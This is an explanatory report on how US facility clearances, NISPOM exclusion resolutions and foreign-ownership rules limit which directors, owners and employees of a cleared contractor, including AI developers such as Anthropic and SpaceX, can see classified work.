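# How US Facility Clearances and Foreign-Ownership Rules Limit What a Contractor's Board, Investors and Staff Can See

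## How the US government clears companies for classified work

Private companies do much of the US government's classified work, from building satellites to writing software. Before a company can take on such work, it needs a facility clearance, which is a government finding that the company itself may have access to classified information. Each person who will handle the information also needs their own personnel clearance.

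The same rules apply to every business, university or other outside body that receives classified information, including AI developers with military or intelligence contracts. They are meant to protect secrets, but they also determine who inside a company can learn what it is doing. A cleared company may exclude most of its directors, owners and employees from its classified work, and it must exclude some of them. This matters for any company that relies on its board, a trust or its staff to check its management, as several AI developers do.

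### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

Officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm its disclosure could do to national security. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. These definitions come from the federal rulebook for contractors, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020). The rulebook is 32 CFR Part 117, usually called the NISPOM rule.

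Some information carries extra controls beyond those for its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information derives from intelligence sources and methods. Special access programs restrict access more tightly than their classification level alone requires. Restricted Data concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear material, and communications security covers the means of keeping government messages secret. Together with all Top Secret information, these four categories make up proscribed information, which matters mostly for companies with foreign owners.

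A personnel clearance makes someone eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. Employers may request no more clearances than their contracts require, and they may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Only US citizens can receive an ordinary clearance. A non-citizen can at most receive a limited access authorization, which never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. The government grants these in rare cases, when a specific contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available.

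In March 2026 the head of the Defense Department's hearings office said that 98 percent of all security clearance applications and reinvestigations had favorable outcomes, according to the minutes of a committee where government and industry discuss the program (NISPPAC, 2026). Most employees who are excluded from a company's classified work were therefore never put forward for a clearance, and only a few were turned down by the government.

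A clearance alone does not entitle a person to see classified information. They must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and a current holder of the information must decide that they have a need-to-know, meaning that they require it for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". Seniority is not a criterion. A director with a Top Secret clearance could argue that overseeing a contract is essential to fulfilling it, but the definition leaves that open, and the holder of the information decides.

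Under the rule, access means "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so a worker who never opens a file but could overhear a briefing has access.

An engineer who leaves the Air Force with a Top Secret clearance and joins a startup that has no facility clearance cannot work on a classified contract there. Under the NISPOM rule, neither a contractor nor its employees may have access to classified information until the government has cleared the company, and employees who are being vetted at the same time as the company must wait until both are cleared. The engineer's clearance is no evidence of who owns the startup or who can give the engineer orders. A cleared company also takes on duties that one employee cannot carry. It must appoint security officials, run a program against insider threats, report any loss of classified information or change of ownership,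 and cooperate with government reviewers.

The company's clearance also limits the level of classified information it can give its employees. If the startup later obtains a Secret clearance, it can give its Top Secret engineer Secret information but nothing higher. It needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises. The startup cannot apply for either approval without a sponsor, which must be a government agency or an already cleared contractor.

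The one exception is that the rule does not limit federal agencies' power to grant access, under other legal authority, to any individual they designate. An intelligence official could arrange a classified briefing for the founder of an uncleared company. The founder would then know something the rest of the company did not, but the company still could not perform a classified contract.

### Who runs the program

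Federal agencies used to run separate industrial security programs. Executive Order 12829 of January 6, 1993 replaced them with a single National Industrial Security Program. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the program's policy. Its *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018) contains binding instructions for agencies. The Secretary of Defense issues and maintains the operating manual for companies.

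For many years that manual was a Defense Department publication that companies agreed to follow when they signed a security agreement with the department. In December 2020 the department published it as a federal regulation. The rule took effect on February 24, 2021, and contractors had six months to comply.

Five agencies have authority over contractors under the program:

- The Department of Defense, which the current administration also calls the Department of War, covers its own contractors and those of the many agencies that have signed agreements with it.
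- The Department of Energy controls access to Restricted Data.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers classified information in its own programs.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence controls intelligence sources and methods, including sensitive compartmented information.
- The Department of Homeland Security runs a program that shares classified threat information with operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power plants. Approval under that program does not count as a facility clearance.

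In practice, most companies deal with one office, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The Defense Department formed it in 2019 by merging its industrial security service with two bodies that investigated people and decided on their clearances. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts and acts for 35 agencies outside the Defense Department. It decides whether a company is eligible, negotiates the terms on which foreign-owned companies can hold a clearance, and inspects companies once they are cleared.

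DCSA has few inspectors for the more than 12,500 cleared facilities it oversees. In fiscal year 2025 it had 479 industrial security staff and completed 4,634 security reviews. Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months, depending on the facility, although DCSA can defer or bring forward reviews according to risk. GAO found that DCSA officials judged in 2023 that they had the resources to oversee only about 25 to 30 percent of the cleared industrial base. DCSA completed 3,618 reviews that year, about 1,000 fewer than in 2025. The reviews check only how well a company protects classified information. The agency that ordered the work and the company's own management must judge whether the work itself is wise or safe.

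Parts of the system are under revision, according to NISPPAC's record of its March 2026 meeting. An industry spokesman introduced "NISP 2.0", a planned modernization of the whole program, and DCSA reported that a handbook on facility clearances was in draft. LaToya Coleman, who represents industry on the committee, asked about a policy on clearances for companies' key managers that had been in development for more than three years. An intelligence official said that a policy on clearances for "overhead" positions was close to being signed.

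### How many companies and people

DCSA reports more than 10,000 cleared companies in *America's Gatekeeper*, an undated page about its work. The number of facilities is higher, at about 13,000 in fiscal year 2024 (DCSA, 2025), because one company can have several.

Many cleared facilities hold no classified material. A single DCSA center oversees some 5,000 of these, about 40 percent of all cleared facilities, whose staff do their classified work at government sites or at other cleared contractors. An AI developer could work this way. Its engineers would travel to a government building to adapt or run a model, and colleagues at headquarters would see no locked room or separate network that might lead them to ask about the work.

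The best recent count of people covers those under continuous vetting, the automated record checks that have largely replaced periodic reinvestigation. A DCSA official said about 948,000 industry employees were enrolled in September 2026, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). These employees make up roughly a quarter of everyone in the system, and the rest are mainly government and military personnel.

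The number of contractor staff who handle classified information is probably well below that. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, estimated that roughly 5.5 million people were eligible for access in early fiscal year 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million held positions that gave them access. Those figures combine contractors with soldiers and civil servants, as does the official chart in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which also omits four intelligence agencies. The ratio for contractors alone is therefore uncertain, though their share with access may be higher because of the rule against keeping a reserve of cleared staff.

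### What directors, officers and shareholders do

Shareholders own the company. Those with voting shares elect the directors and approve a few large decisions, such as a merger, but they do not run the business. The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets the company's direction and approves its biggest commitments. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, manage the company from day to day, and some also sit on the board. Directors need information from the officers because they cannot correct or dismiss an executive over conduct they never hear about. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a statute puts the business under the board's direction, and since the *Caremark* decision of 1996 the courts have expected directors to try in good faith to maintain a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention.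 Classified work limits what directors can learn, because an officer with a clearance may be forbidden to tell them about part of the business.

### Two walls

Two sets of rules can cause that interruption, and they are easy to confuse because both can keep a director out of the room. One covers people without clearances and applies in every cleared company, even those with no foreign owner. The other applies only when a foreign interest has power over the company.

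Both facility clearance and foreign-ownership rules would affect a hypothetical AI developer with 4,000 employees and nine directors, two of whom are not US citizens. A Japanese investor holds 12 percent of the shares and names one of the two non-citizen directors. A Gulf state fund holds another 6 percent in non-voting shares. A US defense agency now wants the developer to adapt its models for classified use.

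Suppose first that the company had no foreign investors and all nine directors were American. The government would still require clearances for the senior management official (the executive accountable for the facility), the facility security officer, and the head of the insider threat program. The other key management personnel are everyone else with power over the company or its classified contracts, including directors. For each of them, the government can require a clearance or let the board pass an exclusion resolution, which formally states that the person will not have access to classified information. Several of the nine directors might be excluded, perhaps because the work does not require them to have access or because they would rather not be investigated. Ordinary employees can be kept out without a resolution. If 100 engineers work on the contract, the other 3,900 people have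 no need-to-know and get no access.

A director excluded in this way keeps their board seat and vote, and can still help dismiss the chief executive, but loses access to information about one part of the business.

A second set of restrictions applies to companies under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The government considers a company under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. Such a company cannot get a new clearance until it has measures in place that satisfy the government. These measures also affect how the company is run. Withholding documents from the foreign owner may not be enough, because an owner who can choose the managers can influence the work without seeing the documents. A mitigation agreement may therefore require new directors approved by the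 government, or transfer the foreign owner's voting rights to cleared Americans.

Limits based on foreign ownership are much less common than those based on facility clearances. ISI Defense's *What Every FSO and Executive Needs to Know About FOCI Compliance*, a guide from a firm that sells compliance services, reports that about 920 of roughly 13,129 facilities, or 7 percent, have a plan to contain foreign ownership or influence.

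Citizenship and foreign ownership are separate obstacles for a director. If the Japanese investor replaced its nominee with an American, citizenship would no longer stand in the way of a clearance. But the new nominee would still represent a foreign owner, and under a mitigation agreement would count as an inside director, whom the company must keep away from classified information. The other non-citizen director represents no investor, so the main obstacle is citizenship. But the NISPOM rule defines a foreign interest to include any person who is not a US citizen or national, so this director's influence could also come under review.

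The Gulf fund has no board seat and no votes, but its stake still counts in the government's assessment because the eCFR text lists even partial ownership by a foreign government as a factor. Neither the clearance rules nor the foreign-ownership rules automatically bar the seven American directors. How many of them learn about the defense contract depends on what the government requires and whom the board chooses to exclude.

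## Choosing which company or subsidiary holds the clearance

The legal entity that the government clears also affects which directors learn about the contract. An AI developer can seek a clearance for its main company, set up a subsidiary to hold one, or supply its models through a partner that is already cleared. Each option gives a different board the chance to see the classified work.

A company usually makes this choice before anyone there has received classified information. In the example company, it may be the last decision about the defense work that all nine directors make with access to the same facts.

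### Sponsorship and eligibility

Under section 117.9 of the NISPOM rule (eCFR text), a company can be sponsored for a clearance as early as the bidding stage if it must see classified information to take part. In the example, the developer's sponsor could be the defense agency or a cleared defense contractor that wants it as a subcontractor. DCSA must find that access would serve a legitimate need of the US or a foreign government and would be consistent with US national security interests, so wanting to enter the market is not enough.

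To obtain a clearance and keep it, the company must also:

- be organized under US law, or in some cases tribal law, and located in the United States or its territories
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business
- have its three mandatory officials cleared, with none of them barred from government contracts
- keep enough cleared employees to carry out the security rules
- be free of any FOCI serious enough to make a clearance contrary to the national interest
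- not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

DCSA uses its judgment on the last two conditions, so a company can meet every factual condition and still be found ineligible. None of the conditions concerns whether the company's product is safe or whether its board can supervise the classified work. A developer incorporated abroad cannot qualify directly and would need an American subsidiary.

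### Interim, limited and lost clearances

DCSA may grant a company an interim clearance while it completes its investigations. If the government then withdraws the temporary clearance of an official who has to be cleared, the company must remove that person from the post or lose its interim clearance. The official cannot appeal the withdrawal. If the chief executive is also the senior management official, the board could have to choose between keeping its chief executive in the post and keeping the classified work.

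A limited clearance covers a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance. The agency that wants the work has to request it, show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. The limits on access apply to all the company's employees, whatever their citizenship. DCSA confirms a limited clearance only to the agency that asked for it. If a developer held limited clearances for two agencies, neither agency could confirm the other's through DCSA.

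A final clearance has no expiry date, but DCSA can invalidate, revoke or terminate it. If DCSA invalidates a clearance, the company may not bid for or win new classified contracts, though it may continue existing ones if the agency concerned agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, and can terminate the clearance of one that no longer needs access. After a revocation or termination, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

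### Clearing the main company

If the example developer seeks a clearance for its main company, the government will examine the nine directors, the senior executives and both foreign investors. Only the company's own cleared directors could see the classified work. The main company also runs the commercial business, so any measures to contain foreign influence could change the board that oversees all 4,000 employees.

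The developer would still need its own clearance if it opened a separate office in Washington for the classified work, because a branch office is part of the same legal entity and the home office must hold a clearance at least as high as that of any of its sites. It would also need one if it signed a classified contract and passed all the classified work to a cleared subcontractor. A prime contractor, the company that contracts directly with the government, needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only they will have access to classified information.

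Having the developer itself hold the clearance helps oversight because the people who decide how to train and release the model can also be cleared to learn how the government uses it. The developer deals with the agency directly and can try to write limits on use into the contract. However, a clearance does not give it a right to such limits or to watch the model in operation.

### Clearing a government subsidiary

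A developer can instead create a subsidiary for its government work. DCSA processes a parent and a subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. If the parent needs one, it must be at least as high as the subsidiary's, and the developer gains little separation. Otherwise, the parent can be formally excluded from access to classified information.

Suppose the example company sets up a subsidiary with five cleared American directors, and DCSA agrees to exclude the parent from access to classified information. The subsidiary's directors could see the classified work if they had a need-to-know, but the parent's nine directors could not, except for any who also held cleared positions at the subsidiary. Even the parent's chief executive could be denied access, because the subsidiary would have its own senior management official. The Japanese and Gulf investors would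 still own part of the subsidiary indirectly, and the government would still examine their influence.

The separation also affects staff, because a contractor may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants. For 100 of the parent's engineers to work on the contract, the subsidiary would have to hire them or engage them as consultants. They would then report to the subsidiary's managers, and their former colleagues could not review their work on the contract.

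The parent could still decide which version of the model to license to the subsidiary and on what terms, and as shareholder it could normally replace the subsidiary's directors. But it would have to rely on those directors to tell it whether the government was keeping to the terms, and they could not reveal classified details. This arrangement suits a company that wants to keep security rules away from its commercial business, but works poorly for one whose safety commitments depend on the parent's board.

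In 2022, Google created a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, to sell to US public bodies. Such a subsidiary could hold a clearance while its parent was excluded, but the existence of Google Public Sector does not show that Google has arranged its clearances that way.

### Supplying models through a cleared partner

A developer can also leave the classified work to another company. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks this way. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a 2024 deal in which the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the secure software platforms and the cloud services that hosted the model.

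A developer that only delivers a model and never receives classified information does not need a facility clearance. Nobody on its board can then see the classified work through the company. The partner's cleared directors may be able to see it, but their job is to oversee the partner, and they have no general duty to check that customers follow the developer's safety policies.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon, details who controls a model supplied in this way. According to the order, Anthropic only provides the model to the department or to a prime contractor. Once the model is deployed, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or view the department's prompts. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for use, and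 Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene.

Anthropic was left with its usage policy, which the partners running the platforms had agreed to. By January 2026 the policy allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban.

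Before the dispute, DCSA had also granted Anthropic itself a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A developer can therefore be cleared and still supply its models through partners, and Anthropic's clearance did not give it direct knowledge of how the department used Claude. This weakens the argument that clearing the main company is enough to preserve oversight. The developer would also need a contract that gives its cleared staff or directors a reason to see how the model is used.

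### Which AI developers are cleared

Anthropic's clearance is on the public record because the court's order mentions it. It can be hard to find out whether other developers hold one, partly because the NISPOM rule forbids contractors to use their clearances for advertising or promotion. The rule does let them advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, and such an ad suggests, but does not confirm, that the company has a facility clearance.

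Cloud service approvals can also be mistaken for facility clearances. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorized Claude for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. Controlled unclassified information is sensitive but falls below the three classification levels. The authorization concerned the security of the service, not whether Anthropic as a company could receive classified information.

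In March 2026, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most advanced) on the Pentagon's classified systems. By early May, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google had also signed agreements allowing the Pentagon to use their models in classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

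The agreements do not show which of the seven companies hold facility clearances, at what level, or in which subsidiary. Amazon's earlier role in hosting Claude on classified networks almost certainly means that some Amazon entity is cleared. An agreement is weaker evidence of a clearance for a company that only develops models, because a cleared partner could run the model for it.

### Anthropic's removal from Pentagon networks

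In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. Developers therefore face the same demand whether they negotiate with the department directly or work through a partner. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

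On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from national security systems. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

That period ended around September 1. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other vendors and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. By then, military users of Maven, a Palantir platform that had relied on Claude, were using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Although Anthropic could refuse the department's terms, it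 had no way to stop the department from giving the same work to another developer.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two statutes. On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and that the designation under the first statute was arbitrary. The judge accepted that the department could still choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal.

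The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

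The designation is separate from Anthropic's facility clearance. It restricts what the government may buy, whereas DCSA revokes a clearance when a company cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the security rules. Anthropic could still lose its clearance if it loses its classified customers, since DCSA can terminate a clearance that a company no longer needs.

### The Bridge Program and faster clearances

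Start-ups may need classified briefings to learn what the military wants, but they often struggle to find a clearance sponsor. Few agencies or contractors have reason to sponsor a company without a prospective contract. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, launched its Bridge Program in August 2026 partly to solve this problem.

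On September 10, officials said DIU planned to invite companies in a chosen field of technology to submit material such as product roadmaps, with the solicitation due within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). DIU would give selected companies a low-cost prototype contract and take them through the clearance process. If DCSA approved a company, DIU would "hold the clearance for that vendor", probably for more than a year.

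Under the NISPOM rule, a clearance is a finding about the company itself, so "hold" probably means that DIU would remain the sponsor and keep the clearance in place while the start-up looked for larger contracts. The start-up would still need its own cleared officials, and its board would have to decide which founders and investors to exclude before it knew whether classified work would become an important part of the business.

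DCSA has also designed a faster process for start-ups backed by venture capital. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, described a "5-to-6X decrease" in the time these companies take to get a clearance. He attributed it to handling facility, personnel and infrastructure requirements in parallel, and to using AI and automation to sort and review cases. Moore did not say how many months the process took before. The same reduction would shorten Anthropic's 18 months to three to four, leaving a board much less time to decide who should be able to see the work.

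## Deciding which directors and officers are cleared and which are excluded

A newly sponsored company has 20 days from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's (DCSA) welcome email to propose which of its leaders will seek clearances, according to the agency's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021). In that time it must submit its ownership and governance documents, including a list of key management personnel and a board resolution excluding those who will stay uncleared. DCSA makes the final decision on whom the company may exclude. Anyone who needs a new clearance must file a background questionnaire by day 45.

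### Who goes on the list

Section 117.7 of the NISPOM rule (*Procedures*, eCFR) requires every company's list to include three security officials, anyone who holds a majority interest in the company, and anyone with "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide issues affecting the management" of the company or the performance of its classified contracts. DCSA must agree to the list.

DCSA's handbook applies this to every director and officer of a corporation. Shareholders do not usually need a clearance, but one with significant control may. A founder who has left management but still holds most of the stock therefore belongs on the list. The word "indirect" could also cover people who hold no office, such as the trustees of a body that appoints directors.

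DCSA works largely from documents. It compares the list with the company's bylaws, stock ledger and board minutes. The list must include even vacant posts if the bylaws provide for them. If the chief executive always follows an adviser's recommendations, that adviser has indirect influence in the ordinary sense, but DCSA would have trouble identifying the adviser from the paperwork.

The list includes all nine directors of the example company and an officer without a board seat, such as the finance chief. Being on the list does not give any of them access to anything.

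### The three officials who need clearances

The senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat official must each hold a clearance at the same level as the company's. All three must be US citizens unless there are exceptional circumstances. One employee may hold more than one of these posts. The facility security officer directs the measures that protect classified information, and the insider threat official runs the program for spotting employees who might leak or misuse it.

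The senior management official has the widest duties. This executive appoints the other two officials, makes decisions based on classified threat reports, and must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". The executive can delegate the work but remains accountable for it. Law firm Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials* notes that the Defense Department added duties for this post when it turned the old manual into a regulation in 2021, and that DCSA later signaled it would hold the executives to them.

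DCSA determines who holds the post from the company's governance documents, so a company cannot simply give it to a convenient junior manager. The holder is normally appointed by the board and reports to it. In most corporations that is the chief executive. Under the handbook, both the chief executive and the president are expected to hold clearances.

The rule therefore requires one manager to know about all the classified operations, but not anyone who supervises that manager. It does give the other key management personnel one regular source of information. Every year the senior management official must certify to DCSA that the company has inspected its own security program and briefed them on the results. The rule makes no exception for excluded directors, so they should at least hear, without classified details, how well the company is protecting its secrets, though the company need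 not tell them what the secret work is for.

### Board chairs

DCSA's handbook states that the chair of the board "must always be cleared", although the NISPOM rule does not include the chair among the people who always need a clearance. Under the handbook, other directors can typically be excluded.

The same requirement appears in the Defense Department's manual for its own agencies, which the Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026) reprinted with additions in March. The manual requires DCSA to clear a corporation's chair at the level of the company's clearance. If the bylaws rotate the position, DCSA must also clear every director who could fill it, although of these directors only the current chair must be cleared before the company is. The reprint suggests that the requirement is still in force, but the underlying text dates from 2018, with changes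 up to 2021, and the Defense Department could drop the requirement without amending the regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel rule, *Key personnel*, requires clearances only for the senior management official and the facility security officer, and lets the agency decide about the rest.

The choice of chair can change how many directors see the work. A company whose chief executive also chairs the board could, in principle, meet the requirements with a single cleared director. A company that rotates the chair among four American independent directors would have to submit all four for clearance. The example company's two non-citizen directors could not chair the board because they cannot get an ordinary clearance.

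### What the exclusion resolution says

When a board excludes someone on the list, it must send DCSA a copy of the resolution. The regulation prescribes the wording, which commits the board to four statements:

- **The person "will not require" access.** The board is stating that they can do their job without classified information. This would be hard to say of a director whose committee supervises the classified contract.
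- **The person "will not have" access.** This covers all classified information disclosed to the company, including anything the person might overhear.
- **The person "can be effectively and formally excluded".** The resolution makes the exclusion formal. To make it effective, the company needs practical measures, such as separate meetings and separate minutes.
- **The person's position would not enable them to "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts.** This concerns the powers of the position, whatever the person intends to do with them.

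The statement about position is hard to reconcile with what directors do. According to an appendix to DCSA's handbook, the chief executive serves at the board's discretion, and a board member's powers include selecting and evaluating the chief executive and approving the chief executive's pay. If the chief executive is also the senior management official, directors are choosing the person accountable for the classified work, and a bad choice could harm that work.

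One excluded director cannot dismiss anyone alone, but a company may pass the same exclusion resolution about several directors. If the example company excludes five of its nine directors, those five are a majority and could replace the chief executive at the next meeting, even though the board has certified that none of them is in a position to do harm.

The regulation is better read narrowly, as distinguishing authority over a company's management from authority over its classified contracts. A director may have the first without the second. If the board voted to replace the chief executive, any successor who became the senior management official would need a clearance and would take on the same security duties. The vote would change who runs the classified work but not the rules for doing it. This reading would explain why DCSA routinely accepts excluded directors.

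It is less convincing when the board decides what work the company will do. Suppose the five excluded directors outvote the other four and forbid the use of the company's models to select military targets. They would have changed the company's policy on classified contracts, and the agency that wanted the targeting system would probably call the effect adverse. An AI developer that expects its board to enforce limits on use is relying on influence that, according to the resolution, the excluded directors do not have.

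Official versions of the resolution differ on this point. DCSA's model text states that the excluded directors "shall not affect adversely" the company's policies or practices, which is a promise about conduct that a director could keep without giving up any votes. The standard wording in the Department of the Air Force reprint omits the statement, although the manual elsewhere allows exclusion only if the person holds no such position. The regulation's version is the most demanding, and a company should expect to use it because it is the binding text.

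A company could make the statement more accurate by giving a committee of cleared directors sole authority over classified work, but the other directors would give up their power to intervene. The manual already has a similar rule for partnerships. If the partners have fully delegated management to an executive committee, DCSA need only clear the committee's members. Alternatively, the company could seek clearances for more directors. Company officials can get clearances when their duties require access, so a board could assign named independent directors to supervise the classified contract and ask DCSA to clear them on that basis. DCSA could still decide that the contract does not require clearing them.

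### Temporary and partial exclusion

Some exclusions last only until the government finishes its checks. The *Temporary Exclusion Resolution*, a one-page form from DCSA's predecessor archived online in 2013, certifies that a named person is being processed and will have no access until there is a decision. A cleared member of management signs the form, so the board does not have to vote. The form contains no claim about the person's position.

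Temporary exclusion matters most after a change of leadership. Under the Defense Department manual, DCSA does not have to invalidate a company's clearance immediately when new managers arrive, as long as the company keeps them away from classified information and promptly submits their forms. If DCSA does not expect to clear them within 30 days, it obtains an exclusion certificate. So if a board dismisses its chief executive over a classified program and hires an outsider without a clearance, the new chief executive may not yet be able to investigate what went wrong.

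A company can also exclude a person from only the higher levels of classified information. If the example company holds a Top Secret clearance, it could seek a Secret clearance for one independent director and exclude that director from Top Secret material. The director could attend a Secret briefing but would have to leave before any discussion of a Top Secret contract. The statement about the director's position would then cover only the company's Top Secret contracts.

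Directors who are not US citizens cannot be cleared. The manual still lets a company with foreign directors obtain a facility clearance if its foreign ties are not too great, but the board must exclude those directors from all classified information and state that they cannot adversely affect classified work. If DCSA doubts that statement about an American director, it can require the director to get a clearance. If it doubts the statement about a foreign director, the company would probably have to reduce that person's powers or appoint a new director.

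### The example company's board

Suppose the example company's nine directors include its chief executive, who is the senior management official, and its president, who chairs the board. The company persuades DCSA that two independent directors need access to supervise the contract, and it excludes everyone else.

| Director | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Cleared | Serves as senior management official |
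| President and chair | Cleared | DCSA requires the chair to hold a clearance |
| Two independent American directors | Cleared | Supervise the classified contract |
| Three other American directors | Excluded | DCSA agrees that they do not need access |
| Japanese investor's nominee | Excluded | Not a US citizen |
| Other non-citizen director | Excluded | Not a US citizen |

Four of the nine directors can see some classified information, but two of them are the executives the board is supposed to supervise. Only the two independent directors can both see that information and judge management from outside. If one of them resigns, the company has only one such director until it gets a replacement cleared.

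Still fewer directors may know about a particular program. A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give anyone access to a special access program or to sensitive compartmented information. The government decides whom to admit, and the company can only nominate people. An agency might admit the chief executive, one independent director and 20 engineers to a program. Two directors would then know about it, and they could not describe it to the other two cleared directors or the five excluded ones. If the agency admitted only the chief executive and the engineers, no other director could check the chief executive's account of the work.

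### Elon Musk's clearance at SpaceX

Press reports about SpaceX show that limits of this kind can apply even to a company's controlling owner. Elon Musk is its chief executive and controls most of its votes. The company launches spy satellites, builds Starshield, a satellite network for government users, and is among the companies whose AI models the Pentagon may use on classified systems.

In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Musk held a Top Secret clearance but had no access to sensitive compartmented information or special access programs. According to Fox Business' summary of the report, *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret work*, about 400 SpaceX employees had access to compartmented information and a smaller number to special access programs. Musk could not enter the company's facilities for classified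 work, and in many cases did not know what classified cargo its rockets carried. The chief executives of Boeing, Lockheed Martin and their joint launch company did have access to compartmented information.

SpaceX had chosen not to seek more access for Musk. Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance* (2024) cites the Journal's report that the company's lawyers had told its top managers not to apply for a higher clearance for him. The government would have asked about his contacts with foreign nationals and his drug use. One of the Journal's sources said the lawyers thought an application might fail, and might even lead to Musk losing the clearance he had. The government had granted that clearance in 2022 after several years, a delay that people familiar with the process attributed to his smoking marijuana on a podcast in 2018.

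Two days after the Journal's report, The New York Times' *Elon Musk and SpaceX Face Federal Reviews After Violations of Security Reporting* (2024) described at least three federal reviews of whether Musk and SpaceX had followed the rules for reporting information such as his meetings with foreign leaders. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, though the Times also cited internal documents.

The Daily Beast reported that Musk's representatives did not respond to the Journal's request for comment. The Independent reported that SpaceX had earlier called claims about Musk's contacts with Russian president Vladimir Putin "misleading" and "unsubstantiated". That response did not address his clearance. Musk's access may have changed after he took a role in the Trump administration in January 2025. A president can grant access to an individual directly, so Musk could have learned about programs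 as a government adviser without SpaceX applying on his behalf.

If the reports were accurate, hundreds of employees knew things about SpaceX's work that its controlling owner did not. He could still dismiss the executives who supervised those employees or withdraw money from their projects. Limiting his access did little to limit his power over the programs, and it made it harder for him to make informed decisions about them.

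The case also shows a gap between the senior management official's duties and required clearance. The official must stay fully informed, and the regulation requires a clearance at the company's level, the highest being Top Secret. An executive with Musk's access could meet the clearance requirement and still be unable to learn about compartmented work. If SpaceX gives the post to an executive with compartmented access, the duty is easier to meet, but that executive is not the person with the most power over the company.

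### When a director loses a clearance

SpaceX's lawyers had reason to worry about a failed application. If the government denies, suspends, withdraws or revokes a required official's clearance, the manual that the Department of the Air Force reprinted requires DCSA to deny, invalidate or revoke the company's clearance. The company can avoid this only by immediately removing the official from their post and excluding them from all classified information.

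DCSA then judges whether the person has really been removed. It considers how serious the allegations are, what the company has done to relieve the person of "authority and influence" over its operations, and how completely it has cut off their access. Resignation alone might not satisfy DCSA if the person is a founder with most of the votes, who, unlike a hired chief executive, could give up the title and still choose a successor. According to the Journal, SpaceX's lawyers considered that the company might have to wall off its classified business more thoroughly from Musk, or obtain a waiver to continue national security work with him as chief executive.

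A director's loss of clearance has milder consequences when the company's own clearance does not depend on it. If one of the example company's two independent directors lost their clearance, the board could probably exclude that director and keep the company's clearance. The excluded director would stay on the board and could still vote. If the president lost their clearance, the company would need a new chair and might need a new president. Either loss would reduce the number of directors who could see the work from four to three.

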